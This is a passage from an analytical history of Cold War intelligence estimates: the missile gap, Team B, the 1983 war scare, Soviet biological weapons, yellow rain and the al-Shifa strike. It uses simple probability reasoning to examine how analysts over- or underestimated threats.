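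Democrats in Congress heard mainly the Air Force's numbers, often through leaks. In *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*, Kennedy put the most critical years of the gap at 1960 to 1964. Eisenhower doubted that there was a gap, partly because an aide had investigated the vanished bomber gap for him and found a string of false assumptions behind it. But he could not publicly explain his confidence without revealing the U-2, the secret aircraft photographing the Soviet Union.

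Critics attacked the administration when it improved its method. In January 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that the new estimate was the first to address what the Soviets would probably do rather than what they could do. Senator Lyndon Johnson then questioned Dulles about why the "yardstick" had changed. Earlier comparisons had set the most the Soviets might build against what the United States actually planned to build, which almost guaranteed a gap.

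Kennedy acknowledged that the evidence was uncertain but argued for acting anyway, saying, "I want us to err on the side of security." In *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy at Luncheon Meeting, Mauston, Wisconsin*, a March 1960 speech, he compared higher military spending to fire insurance. He said the extra cost would be less than 1% of national output and the alternative was to gamble with lives. He also cited a "consistent history of underestimating Soviet strength", and the United States had indeed expected the first Soviet atomic bomb years later than it came.

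Kennedy's argument is much closer to ordinary risk calculation than to Dick Cheney's rule, since he did not ask anyone to treat the gap as certain. Parts of his programme, such as keeping some bombers in the air and building missile submarines, would make a surprise attack less rewarding whatever forces the Soviets had. But the comparison with fire insurance is flawed, because a rival may respond to new missiles by building more of its own, whereas buying insurance does not make a fire more likely. Kennedy also wanted "a margin so large as to preclude any doubt or debate", a standard that sets no limit on how much to buy when the rival is secretive.

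Kennedy could keep campaigning on the missile gap without ignoring the CIA. Dulles briefed him on Soviet missiles on 23 July 1960, as Day's *Of myths and missiles* shows from a letter Dulles wrote to Eisenhower. A week later, the CIA still forecast 150 Soviet launchers for mid-1961. In late 1957, the United States had planned to have only 65 Atlas missiles ready in 1961.

### What corrected the error

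After the Senate hearings, Dulles ordered the agencies to pool their evidence on every suspected Soviet launch site, including a long list the Air Force had not shared. By April 1960 a working group had apparently reviewed about 95 sites. It confirmed one, the test range at Tyuratam, and classed four as possible and 12 as undetermined. It judged the rest doubtful or ruled them out. The review did not settle the dispute, because the Air Force could still say the missiles were somewhere nobody had looked.

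Reconnaissance flights over the Soviet Union were politically risky. Eisenhower had stopped U-2 flights there for 16 months at the height of the controversy because of Soviet protests and hopes for arms control. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected missile sites, including Plesetsk, and the flights ended for good.

The first successful CORONA satellite took its pictures that August and brought back more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. The images were less sharp but covered far more ground, which the agencies needed to show that missiles were absent. Over the following year, CORONA images showed that many suspected sites had no missiles or were only in early construction.

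Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, was passing secrets to the CIA and the British. In a report of May 1961 he called the missile gap a hoax and said that the Soviet ICBM force was practically non-existent, though he warned that the country would eventually have many missiles. His word alone could not settle the question, but test launches had by then revealed a new and more practical missile, the SS-7, which explained why the Soviets might have skipped mass deployment of the SS-6. The satellite images, the test data and Penkovsky's reports came from separate sources, so they were unlikely to share the same mistake.

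In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to 10 to 25 ICBM launchers, although they thought they had good intelligence on only just over half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. The Air Force dissented again. The American debate was about missiles that did not exist, but the threat to Europe was real and large. In the same document the agencies estimated that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe. The agencies had been roughly right about that number before, but they now conceded that the Soviets evidently wanted more of these missiles than they had supposed.

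### What the gap caused

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no sign of a missile gap. Reeves writes in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises* that the resulting headline infuriated the president. According to Kaplan, senior officials generally accepted that there was no gap by about March. The United States still built 1,000 ICBMs. Naftali says that Kennedy asked McNamara why the country had to buy so many when the Soviets had so few. The answer was political, since nobody wanted to risk a new Soviet programme putting the United States behind four years later.

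The false estimates therefore cannot account for the whole build-up, because much of it continued after they were corrected, but they did help to start it. After the Soviet launches of 1957, the United States began or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. Stoertz concludes that the estimates "contributed" to the crisis but did not cause it. He blames the shock of the Soviet launches and public comparisons of forecast Soviet forces with planned American ones. He was a CIA officer reviewing his own agency's work, so he had a motive to play down its role, but the Gaither Report and the campaign speeches support his account.

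Historians also disagree about how far the American build-up drove the Soviet one. Kaplan thinks the 1,000 missiles may have spurred Moscow to match them, but acknowledges that others believe Moscow would have done so anyway. The American agencies concluded in September 1961 that urgent work on the second generation of Soviet ICBMs had probably begun in about 1958, well before Kennedy took office. This suggests that a Soviet build-up was coming in any case, but does not show whether it would have been as large.

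Naftali argues that Soviet records show leaders who feared an American attack and were not seeking the ability to strike first. In late 1959 Khrushchev decided to cut conventional forces and rely on missiles that would not be ready for years, and he bluffed to hide Soviet weakness in the meantime. The bluff worsened the security dilemma by encouraging the Americans to build more, which left him further behind.

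In late 1961 the Kennedy administration exposed Khrushchev's bluff in a public speech by the deputy secretary of defense, although it could have told him privately. Naftali believes that Khrushchev responded by putting pressure on the United States around the world, and that this led to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Prados wonders whether the speech was just a response in kind to Khrushchev's boast about sausages. If Naftali is right, some of the danger came from how the administration announced the truth, even though its estimates were by then close to correct.

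## 1974 to 1983: Team B in Washington and the watch for a first strike in Moscow

In the 1970s a group of American critics warned that the Soviet Union was preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. A few years later, Soviet intelligence officers were looking for signs that the United States was about to start one. Both groups treated the other side's weapons as evidence of its intentions, and both overestimated the danger. But the American critics could cite a real intelligence failure. For most of the 1960s, US intelligence agencies had forecast far fewer missiles than the Soviet Union went on to build.

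### Wohlstetter's argument

In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, who had written "The Delicate Balance of Terror", argued that American estimates had understated Soviet missile deployments for years. His argument contradicted the usual lesson of the missile gap, that intelligence agencies exaggerate.

Declassified estimates support him for the 1960s. Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, compares the forecasts with later counts of ICBM launchers.

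| Date of estimate | Forecast | Forecast for | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1963 | 400–700 | 1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 400–700 | mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–800 | mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–1,000 | mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| October 1966 | 800–1,200 | mid-1976 | 1,601 |

The Soviets exceeded the top of the estimated range every time. Even the Air Force, usually the most alarmed of the agencies, expected only 600 to 900 launchers by mid-1970. Analysts had assumed that Moscow wanted "a satisfactory deterrent" and that a few hundred well-protected missiles would provide one. Garthoff finds that assumption hard to understand, since the United States also wanted a deterrent and had already chosen to build more than 1,000.

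But the agencies also overestimated some Soviet forces. In the late 1960s they thought the Soviets might deploy up to 7,000 launchers for shooting down missiles, and Moscow later agreed by treaty to keep no more than 100. From 1974 to 1986 every annual estimate overstated how fast the Soviets would modernise their strategic forces. Wohlstetter was right that an important run of forecasts were too low, but raising later estimates to correct for this would have made them less accurate. The forecasts of 1957 and 1964 erred in opposite directions for much the same reason: analysts did not know what Soviet leaders wanted and had to make assumptions.

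The Soviet build-up that analysts had underestimated changed the nuclear balance less than one would think from the launcher counts. The United States had stopped adding missiles in 1967 and begun fitting each one with several warheads that could hit separate targets. In 1980 it had 9,200 strategic warheads, compared with the Soviet Union's 6,000. The low forecasts did more damage to the analysts' reputation, and Garthoff thinks they led to greater alarm in the 1970s.

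### The Team B experiment

Some members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, thought the estimates of 1974 and 1975 were too complacent. They proposed giving a group of critics the same secret data as the government's analysts and asking for a rival estimate. William Colby, the director of the CIA, refused, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976. Two of the three panels studied missile accuracy and air defence. The third, which studied Soviet objectives, is usually what people mean by Team B. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it, and its advisers included Paul Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz.

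Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) openly states that the organisers deliberately picked analysts known for "a more somber view of the Soviet strategic threat" than the agencies held. They were to find out whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious, and so more threatening, than the official estimates allowed, and nobody asked a second group to examine whether those aims were less ambitious.

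After at most twelve weeks' work, Team B concluded that the Soviet Union sought global hegemony and "effective strategic superiority", and that its leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. It thought the danger might peak as early as 1980 to 1983. It blamed the agencies' milder view on mirror imaging, arguing that American analysts regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide and had wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders did too.

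The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* accepted that outside review was legitimate and that the B teams had made some valid criticisms, especially on technical questions. But it found that the panel on Soviet objectives reflected only one segment of opinion. The panel spent much of its effort attacking old estimates, although the advisory board and the CIA director had agreed that it would write alternatives to parts of the new one. One-sided accounts of its work also leaked to the press.

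### The submarine detector nobody had found

American missile submarines were the part of the nuclear force least exposed to a surprise attack, so a Soviet method of finding them in the open ocean would have been very dangerous. The intelligence agencies thought the Soviets had little chance of developing one within ten years. Team B replied that the Soviets had spent heavily on detecting submarines by means other than sound, such as the magnetic disturbance a submarine causes. Given that effort, it found "the absence of a deployed system by this time" difficult to understand, and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed some systems without the Americans noticing.

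As with the missing ICBM sites of 1960, how far a failed search should lower belief depends on how likely it was to succeed:

odds after finding nothing = odds before × (chance of finding nothing if the system exists ÷ chance of finding nothing if it does not).

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a detector exists. Suppose also that a search never produces false signs of one. If the search had an 80% chance of noticing a real detector, finding nothing should reduce the analyst's estimate to about 5%. If it had a 10% chance, the estimate should fall only to about 18%. If it had no chance, the estimate should stay at 20%. Finding nothing does not make the detector more likely in any of these cases.

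Team B's reasoning may have seemed persuasive because finding no system can make a hidden one more likely. Suppose that, because of the heavy spending, an analyst gives a 50% chance that the research has failed, a 30% chance that it has produced a system American intelligence would see, and a 20% chance that it has produced a hidden one. If American intelligence sees no system, that rules out the second possibility, and the chance of a hidden system rises from 20% to 29%. But the chance that the research has failed also rises, from 50% to 71%, and the chance of any working system falls from 50% to 29%. Team B emphasized the hidden system and neglected the simpler explanation, that the problem was very hard.

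Team B had a better argument against the agencies' ten-year forecast. The agencies' analysts admitted that they knew little about the Soviet research, so their evidence did not support a firm prediction that it would fail, and Team B was right to insist that the chance of success was not zero. But knowing so little is a reason to leave an estimate unchanged rather than raise it. The threat that Garthoff says Team B feared never appeared.

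### Forecasts and later counts

Team B expected the Soviets to have built "perhaps 500" Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had 235. The bomber mattered because the Air Force and Team B believed it could attack the United States, while the CIA thought the Soviets meant it for targets in Europe and Asia. Team B conceded that the Soviets had few tanker aircraft, had practised little refuelling and kept the bombers at bases suited to nearer targets. But it pointed out that the US Air Force planned to refuel its own FB-111, which had a shorter range, for attacks on the Soviet Union. This argument judged Soviet plans by American ones, which is the mirror imaging Team B had accused others of. The Soviets eventually used the Backfire as the CIA had expected.

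Team B also worried that the Soviets would convert their mobile medium-range SS-20 missiles into ICBMs, but they never did. It denied that the civilian economy was limiting Soviet strategic forces, or was likely to in the foreseeable future, although Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of military spending. Garthoff concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate proved wrong. He was writing in a volume that the CIA published about its own work, but any bias toward the agency would not change the bomber count.

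The agencies made some of the same mistakes on their own. After Soviet missile tests in late 1977 and early 1978 went better than expected, the agencies overestimated the accuracy of Soviet ICBMs and predicted that American silo-based missiles would be vulnerable by 1980 or 1981. Politicians called this the "window of vulnerability". The agencies later moved the predicted date to the early 1990s. Podvig, in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), reports that some projections were as high as 14,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s, and he concludes that the window never existed.

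### The case for Team B on doctrine

Team B's defenders can reasonably say that its main subject was Soviet thinking and that bomber numbers were secondary. Soviet military writers did treat nuclear war as something to prepare to fight. The Soviet Union had hardened more than 700 command posts and other facilities against nuclear attack, and Team B estimated Soviet civil defence spending at about a billion dollars a year. Preparing to fight a war can also deter one, so analysts who saw preparation and deterrence as alternatives were likely to misunderstand Soviet plans. Even the official estimate of December 1976 said that the Soviets were striving for forces that would leave them better off than the United States if war came.

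But a country can want to come out of a war ahead without expecting to, or being willing to start one. Team B saw no reason the Soviets would not reach their goal of keeping casualties below 10 million. The CIA later calculated that an American attack would immediately kill about 85 million people if the Soviets had made little preparation. Even with full use of shelters and complete evacuation of the cities, it would kill 15 million.

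American leaders also planned to win. *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth*, a defence of the exercise written ten years later, reports an American official's remark that anyone in his position who did not prepare to prevail in a war deserved impeachment. The article presents this as a sign that Washington had given up its old doctrine of mutual destruction. The remark also suggests a difficulty for Team B's method, because a Soviet analyst who applied the method to it would have concluded that the United States was planning to win a nuclear war.

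### Operation RYAN

Some Soviet analysts had reached roughly that conclusion. Accurate new American missiles and, from March 1983, President Reagan's plan for a missile shield made them fear that the United States would one day be able to strike first and survive the retaliation. They also overestimated individual weapons, as Team B had. The Pershing II missile, which NATO was about to deploy in West Germany, could fly 1,800 kilometres, not far enough to reach Moscow, but Warsaw Pact sources put its range at 2,500.

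Soviet leaders of the time remembered Germany's surprise attack of June 1941. From the early 1980s the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, developed Operation RYAN, a programme to detect preparations for a nuclear missile attack (RYAN abbreviates the Russian term for such an attack). Miles writes in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that officers were to watch for military signs, such as extra maintenance on nuclear missiles, but also for unusually full car parks at government buildings, large blood drives, museums moving their collections and the mass slaughter of livestock. In February 1983 the KGB sent some of its foreign stations a preliminary list of signs.

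A request like this tends to produce its own confirmation, because nearly every sign has an innocent explanation and some signs on a long list are bound to appear. The final version of the list, completed in 1986, had 292 entries. If each had a 5% chance of turning up in an ordinary week, an officer able to check them all would see about 15 a week in peacetime. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, said that stations had to report alarming information even when they doubted it. Headquarters could then read the many warnings as proof of danger when they mostly reflected what it had asked for. To judge the danger, it also needed to know how often the same signs appeared when nothing was wrong, and what the officers thought of them.

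The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990) describes a KGB computer model that measured Soviet power relative to American power. The American score was fixed at 100, and a Soviet score of 60 was considered safe. By 1984 the Soviet score was 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military were to tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. The board found no evidence that the model was tied to military plans, and could not tell how much it influenced the Politburo, the top Soviet leadership.

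Miles thinks this side of RYAN has been greatly exaggerated. East German records show that it was still a research project in 1983, and a month before the supposed crisis the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told East German colleagues that the fundamental decisions about it had yet to be made. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, called it a "burdensome waste of time". These records come from services that were working on the project, so they are better evidence of its state than American reconstructions. Still, the KGB sent out its list and collected the replies even though the computer system was unfinished.

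### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO staffs rehearsed the move from conventional to nuclear war in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, saw this and advised against raising the American alert in response.

Gordievsky later said KGB headquarters had sent its stations urgent telegrams about an alert at American bases, and that Moscow feared the exercise was cover for a first strike. American analysts doubted that this fear was real. In December 1983 the CIA judged that Moscow was "playing up the 'war danger'", according to the National Security Archive, a research group that campaigns to declassify government records. Two intelligence estimates in 1984 said firmly that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict.

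Perroots remained worried, and his protest on retiring in 1989 led the advisory board to look again. After more than 75 interviews, the board concluded that Soviet fears had been genuine and that American actions in 1983 might inadvertently have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The board, which had helped to set up Team B in 1976 because it thought analysts were missing Soviet ambition, now thought they had missed Soviet fear. The National Security Archive announced that the war scare had been real when it obtained the board's report in 2015.

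Miles disagrees, arguing that the story rests almost entirely on Gordievsky and that nobody has found the telegram in the archives. East German officers knew the exercise's script in advance, and their spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. Soviet officers listened every hour to the channels NATO would use to order a nuclear strike. The Soviet alert also ended on 9 November, the day the exercise reached the use of nuclear weapons, when anyone who suspected a disguised attack should have been most afraid.

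The Politburo's next two meetings dealt mainly with domestic matters, and several senior officials later said that the exercise never came to their attention. The Politburo had held an emergency meeting in September after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, so a feared nuclear attack would very probably have left a trace. The absence of one makes it unlikely that Soviet leaders came close to launching a strike that week, though it is not conclusive, because the KGB's archives are still largely closed and retired officials may have reasons to play down a panic.

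It is less damaging to the board's broader claim that Soviet leaders feared where American policy was heading. Miles accepts much of that claim. The same distinction will matter for Chinese fears of American AI. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB and soon to lead the country, said that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". He thought it wanted enough superiority to get its way without fighting, which is close to what Team B believed about the Soviet Union.

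The board's best criticism of the 1984 estimates holds even if Miles is right about Able Archer. It wanted analysts to set out each plausible explanation of Soviet behaviour, estimate its probability, and consider what would happen if the government wrongly rejected it. It accepted that an analyst in 1984 might reasonably have thought propaganda or a Kremlin power struggle more likely than real fear. But wrongly dismissing real fear would have been the most dangerous mistake, and guarding against it could be as simple as declining to match an alert. Perroots had done that on instinct, because nobody had told him Soviet thinking might have changed.

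## Intelligence on biological weapons since 1942

Biological weapons use bacteria, viruses or toxins to harm people, animals or crops. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972, then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Western governments did not learn its size until one of its scientists defected in 1989. Before then, the United States had publicly accused the Soviets of supplying a poison to their allies in Southeast Asia, but much of the physical evidence turned out to be bee faeces. American intelligence thus raised a false alarm about the Soviet Union while missing the real threat from its weapons programme.

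### Why these programmes are hard to see

Satellites could settle the missile gap because an ICBM launch site is big and looks like little else, but a biological weapons plant can look like a brewery. Smithson points out in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* that the same fermenters make medicines, dairy products, alcohol and biofuels, and that the buildings show few signs of their purpose from outside. At Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, the Soviets had ten four-storey fermenters that could make 300 tonnes of anthrax in ten months, and nothing on the exterior indicated they were there. A programme can also be small. Iraq's employed about 500 people before the 1991 Gulf War.

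Access to a laboratory is of limited help in identifying a weapons programme, because defensive research can involve the same work. Scientists who develop a vaccine have to grow the pathogen, and those who test masks or detectors may have to spray germs in a sealed chamber. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) allows such work for protective purposes, so whether a laboratory is legal can depend on what its owners intend and how much they make. A fermenter is therefore very weak evidence of a weapons programme, because a legitimate vaccine plant would have one too.

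Even the staff of a weapons institute may not know that its work is offensive. Slides on the Soviet programme from CISSM (2019), a security research centre at the University of Maryland, describe two layers of cover story, one telling outsiders that an institute did civilian work and another telling many employees that it did defensive work. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia with a staff of 4,200, only 30 people had clearance to know that the work was offensive. Many others must have guessed, but a spy on the staff could still have reported in good faith that Vector was working on defence.

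### The wartime programmes

British and American scientists began work on biological weapons during the Second World War largely because they expected Germany and Japan to use them. In 1942, Britain tested anthrax bombs on sheep on Gruinard Island, off the Scottish coast. It also made five million cattle cakes laced with anthrax to kill German livestock if it needed to retaliate. President Roosevelt approved an American programme, also in 1942. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies prepared more than a million doses of vaccine against botulinum toxin, which they feared German flying bombs might carry.

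Germany had no such weapon. Hitler had forbidden offensive research, and although a few scientists and SS officials pursued some anyway, they produced nothing the army could use. Much of the German work was on defence against an Allied attack. As with the atomic bomb, the Allies had prepared against a German programme that hardly existed. The vaccine was still sensible worst-case planning, since it protected soldiers whether or not the threat was real. The cattle cakes and anthrax bombs differed from the vaccine because they created a new weapon.

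The Japanese threat was real. Unit 731, an army organisation in occupied Manchuria, killed thousands of prisoners in experiments, and Japanese forces spread plague in Chinese cities. China reported the attacks at the time, but many Western experts doubted the reports.

The Allied programmes in turn alarmed Soviet leaders. The Soviet Union had started its own programme in 1928, when hardly any other country had one, and after the war it drew on captured Japanese scientists and American publications. Smithson reports that Soviet leaders stepped up the work partly because they discovered that the United States, Britain and Canada had been developing biological weapons together. In an example of the security dilemma, the Allies' fear of Germany, which proved mostly unfounded, had led them to develop weapons that the Soviets had good reason to fear.

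### Why Moscow expanded its programme

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. The Soviet Union dropped its opposition to a British proposal for a treaty in 1971 and negotiated the final text with the Americans. The two countries removed a ban on research and a system of on-site inspection from the British draft, according to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme.

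The demand for it came largely from Yuri Ovchinnikov, a well-connected biochemist who wanted money for genetic engineering, a field in which the Soviet Union was far behind. Zilinskas (2016) argues in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that he got the money by "playing the military card". Ovchinnikov supposedly said that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. Zilinskas isn't sure the quotation is genuine, but former weapons scientists largely agreed that Ovchinnikov was the most influential advocate. His ally in the army was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme and had to defend it against officers who thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless.

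Both men could argue that the Americans were still at work. Soviet officials behaved as if they doubted Nixon. Health minister Boris Petrovsky toured the former American weapons laboratories in August 1972 and complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists at mandatory briefings that the United States was developing biological weapons and that they must do the same.

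How far the leaders believed this is less clear. Zilinskas thinks that the heads of Soviet intelligence must have seen raw reports showing that the American programme had ended, and that they had reason to withhold them, since military intelligence regularly exaggerated American strength to win money for weapons. He also sees mirror imaging, the assumption that an adversary works the way one's own side does. In 1970 an American army journal published an article about weapons that would exploit genetic differences between races. In the Soviet Union such an article would almost always have had official approval, so Soviet officers were likely to take it as a statement of American plans.

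American deception had given the Soviets another reason to doubt Nixon's announcement. From about 1965, the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. One of their channels was Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer secretly working for the Americans. After the announcement, the FBI and the Army began telling the Soviets that the United States was keeping a hidden offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

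In *Polyakov's Run* (2000), Garthoff asked whether the deception had backfired. The timing would fit, because Ovchinnikov reportedly sent his proposal to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971. In their 2012 history of the Soviet programme, Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the operation "a horrendous mistake". They thought it might have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the American programme continued, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

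Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision. He had found no mention of it in Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992, and the Soviet officials and scientists he interviewed gave him no reason to think it had mattered. Soviet intelligence also never identified a site for the supposed secret American work. The lack of any mention in those papers is only modest evidence, since they date from at least 15 years after the decision and the original records remain closed. But Ovchinnikov and Smirnov had strong motives of their own, and Garthoff traced a secret Soviet decree on chemical and biological warfare to August 1967, when the United States did have a programme to match. The deception may have made doubters easier to persuade, but it is unlikely to have created the Soviet programme.

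Whatever Soviet leaders believed about the American biological weapons program, the treaty gave them no way to check and gave the Americans no way to prove they had ended it. The treaty also made cheating attractive, because a country that thought its rival had disarmed could gain a weapon nobody was preparing for, and one that thought its rival was cheating could justify its own program as keeping up.

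### What Western intelligence missed

In 1969 the CIA judged that the Soviet military was sceptical about biological weapons and that political considerations would weigh heavily against using them first. Smithson calls this "far off the mark", but it may have been more accurate when the CIA wrote it than her criticism suggests. Igor Domaradskij, a former Soviet weapons scientist, said that the high command was then considering closing the programme. The judgement was badly out of date within about two years, and the agencies had few sources who could have told them so.

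Captured German files correctly identified Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea as a test site for biological weapons. In 1965 American analysts examined photographs of the island but did not identify it as a test site, partly because its test grids looked small and unlike those at American proving grounds. It also had no sophisticated airstrip, and the wind blew towards it from an inhabited island three miles away. In 1986 the US Defense Intelligence Agency still listed it only as a "candidate" test site.

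The plainest clue to the Soviet weapons programme was an accident in April 1979, when workers at a military plant in Sverdlovsk removed a clogged air filter and failed to replace it, and anthrax spores drifted over the neighbourhood. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* gives the Soviet figures as 96 cases and 66 deaths, but the true toll is unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most hospital records. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The news reached the West that autumn and surprised analysts, who had missed every sign that the Soviets were making material for biological weapons, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*.

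American agencies worked out the cause fairly quickly. One of their informants was a doctor whose colleagues had treated patients with symptoms that infected meat did not explain. In the U.S. State Department's *Intelligence Assessment*, a Carter administration document, most agencies concluded that there was a "high probability" of an active weapons programme at the plant. The State Department dissented because it thought the evidence of current production was inadequate, though it accepted that the accident involved weapons stocks. The majority was right, but the dissent was a reasonable reading of a single accident.

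Proof came much later, after the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson took a team to Russia in 1992 to investigate. In the late 1980s he had found the Soviet explanation, contaminated meat, plausible. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, by Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military base. Livestock had died further along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. Contaminated meat was unlikely to have produced that pattern. The American agencies had been right about the base but wrong about details. In 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency put the release at ten kilograms of anthrax after an explosion, whereas Smithson puts it at about 100 grams.

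During the 1980s American analysts also came to believe that the Soviets were trying to engineer new germs, and they identified at least seven military sites. These estimates were broadly correct, but they persuaded few people. Doug MacEachin, who ran arms control intelligence at the CIA, said they "went beyond the evidence too many times". His complaint was still fair, because a reader in 1985 could not tell these estimates from the other alarming estimates about the Soviets in those years, many of which were wrong.

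Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. He described a network of ostensibly civilian institutes called Biopreparat and its work on genetically engineered germs. Until then, British and American officials had tended to assume that a country with nuclear weapons would not bother with biological ones. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected in 1992 and said the whole programme involved about 65,000 people. One of the American scientists who questioned him dismissed his account of engineered germs as "sheer fantasy".

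Later visits to factories such as Stepnogorsk showed enormous capacity, but Western experts did not confirm everything that Alibek said. Smithson repeats his claim that the Soviets planned to load smallpox and plague on SS-18 missiles aimed at American cities, but Leitenberg found no evidence that they ever had a biological warhead for an ICBM. Soviet bombers could not have reached any part of the continental United States except Alaska, so the weapons mainly threatened Europe and China. The stockpile consisted of ordinary strains because the engineered ones were not ready until about 1990.

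Analysts following a worst-case doctrine would have been right about the Soviet programme, but the doctrine would not have settled how to respond. Keeping American biological weapons would have added little to the nuclear deterrent and confirmed what the KGB was telling Soviet scientists. The serious gap was in defence against these diseases, for which Zilinskas thinks every NATO country would have been poorly prepared. Better vaccines, antibiotic stocks and disease surveillance would have been worth buying even if a Soviet programme had seemed fairly unlikely, because they also help against natural outbreaks.

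### Yellow rain

In September 1981 Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, announced that the United States had physical evidence of toxin warfare by Soviet allies in Laos and Cambodia. Hmong refugees from Laos, many of whom had fought on the American side in the Vietnam War, had described aircraft spraying a yellow substance that made people ill and killed some of them. A laboratory had found mycotoxins, poisons made by moulds, on a leaf and stem from Cambodia. The administration later estimated that such attacks had killed more than 10,000 people in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan.

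Later investigations undermined the case. Other scientists examined the yellow spots and found that they consisted largely of pollen, whose grains were empty, as they are after a bee has digested them. Meselson and the bee biologist Thomas Seeley went to Thailand, where they watched swarms of wild honeybees leave their nests and defecate together in flight, showering the two men with yellow droplets. British and US Army laboratories tested many samples and could not confirm the toxins. American investigators re-interviewed the refugees and found that much of the testimony was hearsay or inconsistent.

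The bee finding explains the spots but not every illness. Some researchers still argue that attacks of some kind took place, and the US government never withdrew the charge. But there is now little evidence that the Soviets supplied mycotoxins. According to CISSM's slides, which draw on interviews with people from the Soviet programme, the programme produced none. In 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency still listed mycotoxins among Soviet weapons, alongside anthrax and plague, which the Soviets did have.

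The same officials were considering Sverdlovsk and yellow rain at the same time. More suspicion of Moscow would have helped them assess Sverdlovsk but worsened their error on yellow rain. Doctors' reports, the heavy military clean-up and odd Soviet health statistics all pointed to the same base at Sverdlovsk, while the yellow rain charge depended on a few positive tests that other laboratories could not repeat. Anyone who knew that Haig's yellow rain charge was weak also had some reason to discount the stronger charge about Sverdlovsk.

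### The strike on al-Shifa

On 20 August 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa factory in Khartoum, Sudan, and killed a night watchman. Al-Qaeda had bombed two American embassies in East Africa thirteen days earlier. President Clinton's officials said that the factory was linked to Osama bin Laden and to the production of the nerve agent VX, a chemical weapon. They had some reports of financial ties, but the main physical evidence was one soil sample that a CIA agent had collected near the plant. It contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make VX.

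The factory made a large share of Sudan's medicines, though the officials had said it made none. State Department analysts had doubted the evidence, and a chemist working for the factory's owner later found no trace of EMPTA in samples from the ruins. In 1999 the US government released the owner's frozen assets rather than defend its case in court. It never admitted a mistake, and nobody has shown conclusively how the chemical got into the first sample, if it was there.

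A single positive sample can greatly raise the probability that a factory is making weapons ingredients without making that probability high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts had given the factory a 5% chance of making ingredients for nerve agent, and that a sample tests positive 90% of the time if the factory makes them and 5% of the time if it doesn't, because of contamination or a similar chemical. One positive result raises the chance to about 49%. A second positive result, from a sample that somebody else collected and another laboratory tested, would raise it to about 94%.

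Samuel Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, defended the strike by asking what officials would have said if they had spared the factory and terrorists had then released nerve gas in the New York subway. Dick Cheney turned similar reasoning into a rule three years later. Berger's question presented only two options, bombing the factory or ignoring it, but officials could also have collected more soil or looked up what the factory sold.

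### Russia's claims about Ukraine

In March 2022, soon after invading Ukraine, Russia claimed to have found a network of American-funded biological weapons laboratories there. The United States had paid for laboratories in Ukraine to monitor disease and store dangerous germs safely, but Russia presented no credible evidence of weapons work. In November, Russia asked the UN Security Council to set up an investigation, and only China voted with it. Three members voted against and ten abstained.

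CISSM's *Russian disinformation related to biological weapons, 1998-2021* (2021) traces similar accusations about laboratories in other former Soviet republics back to 1998. Most of those laboratories had belonged to the Soviet weapons programme before the United States helped pay to turn them into public health centres, and CISSM concludes that the Russian government knows the accusations are false. Moscow had been inventing such stories since 1949. For example, it accused the United States of germ warfare in Korea, and Soviet officials acknowledged in documents from 1953 that the charge was a fraud.

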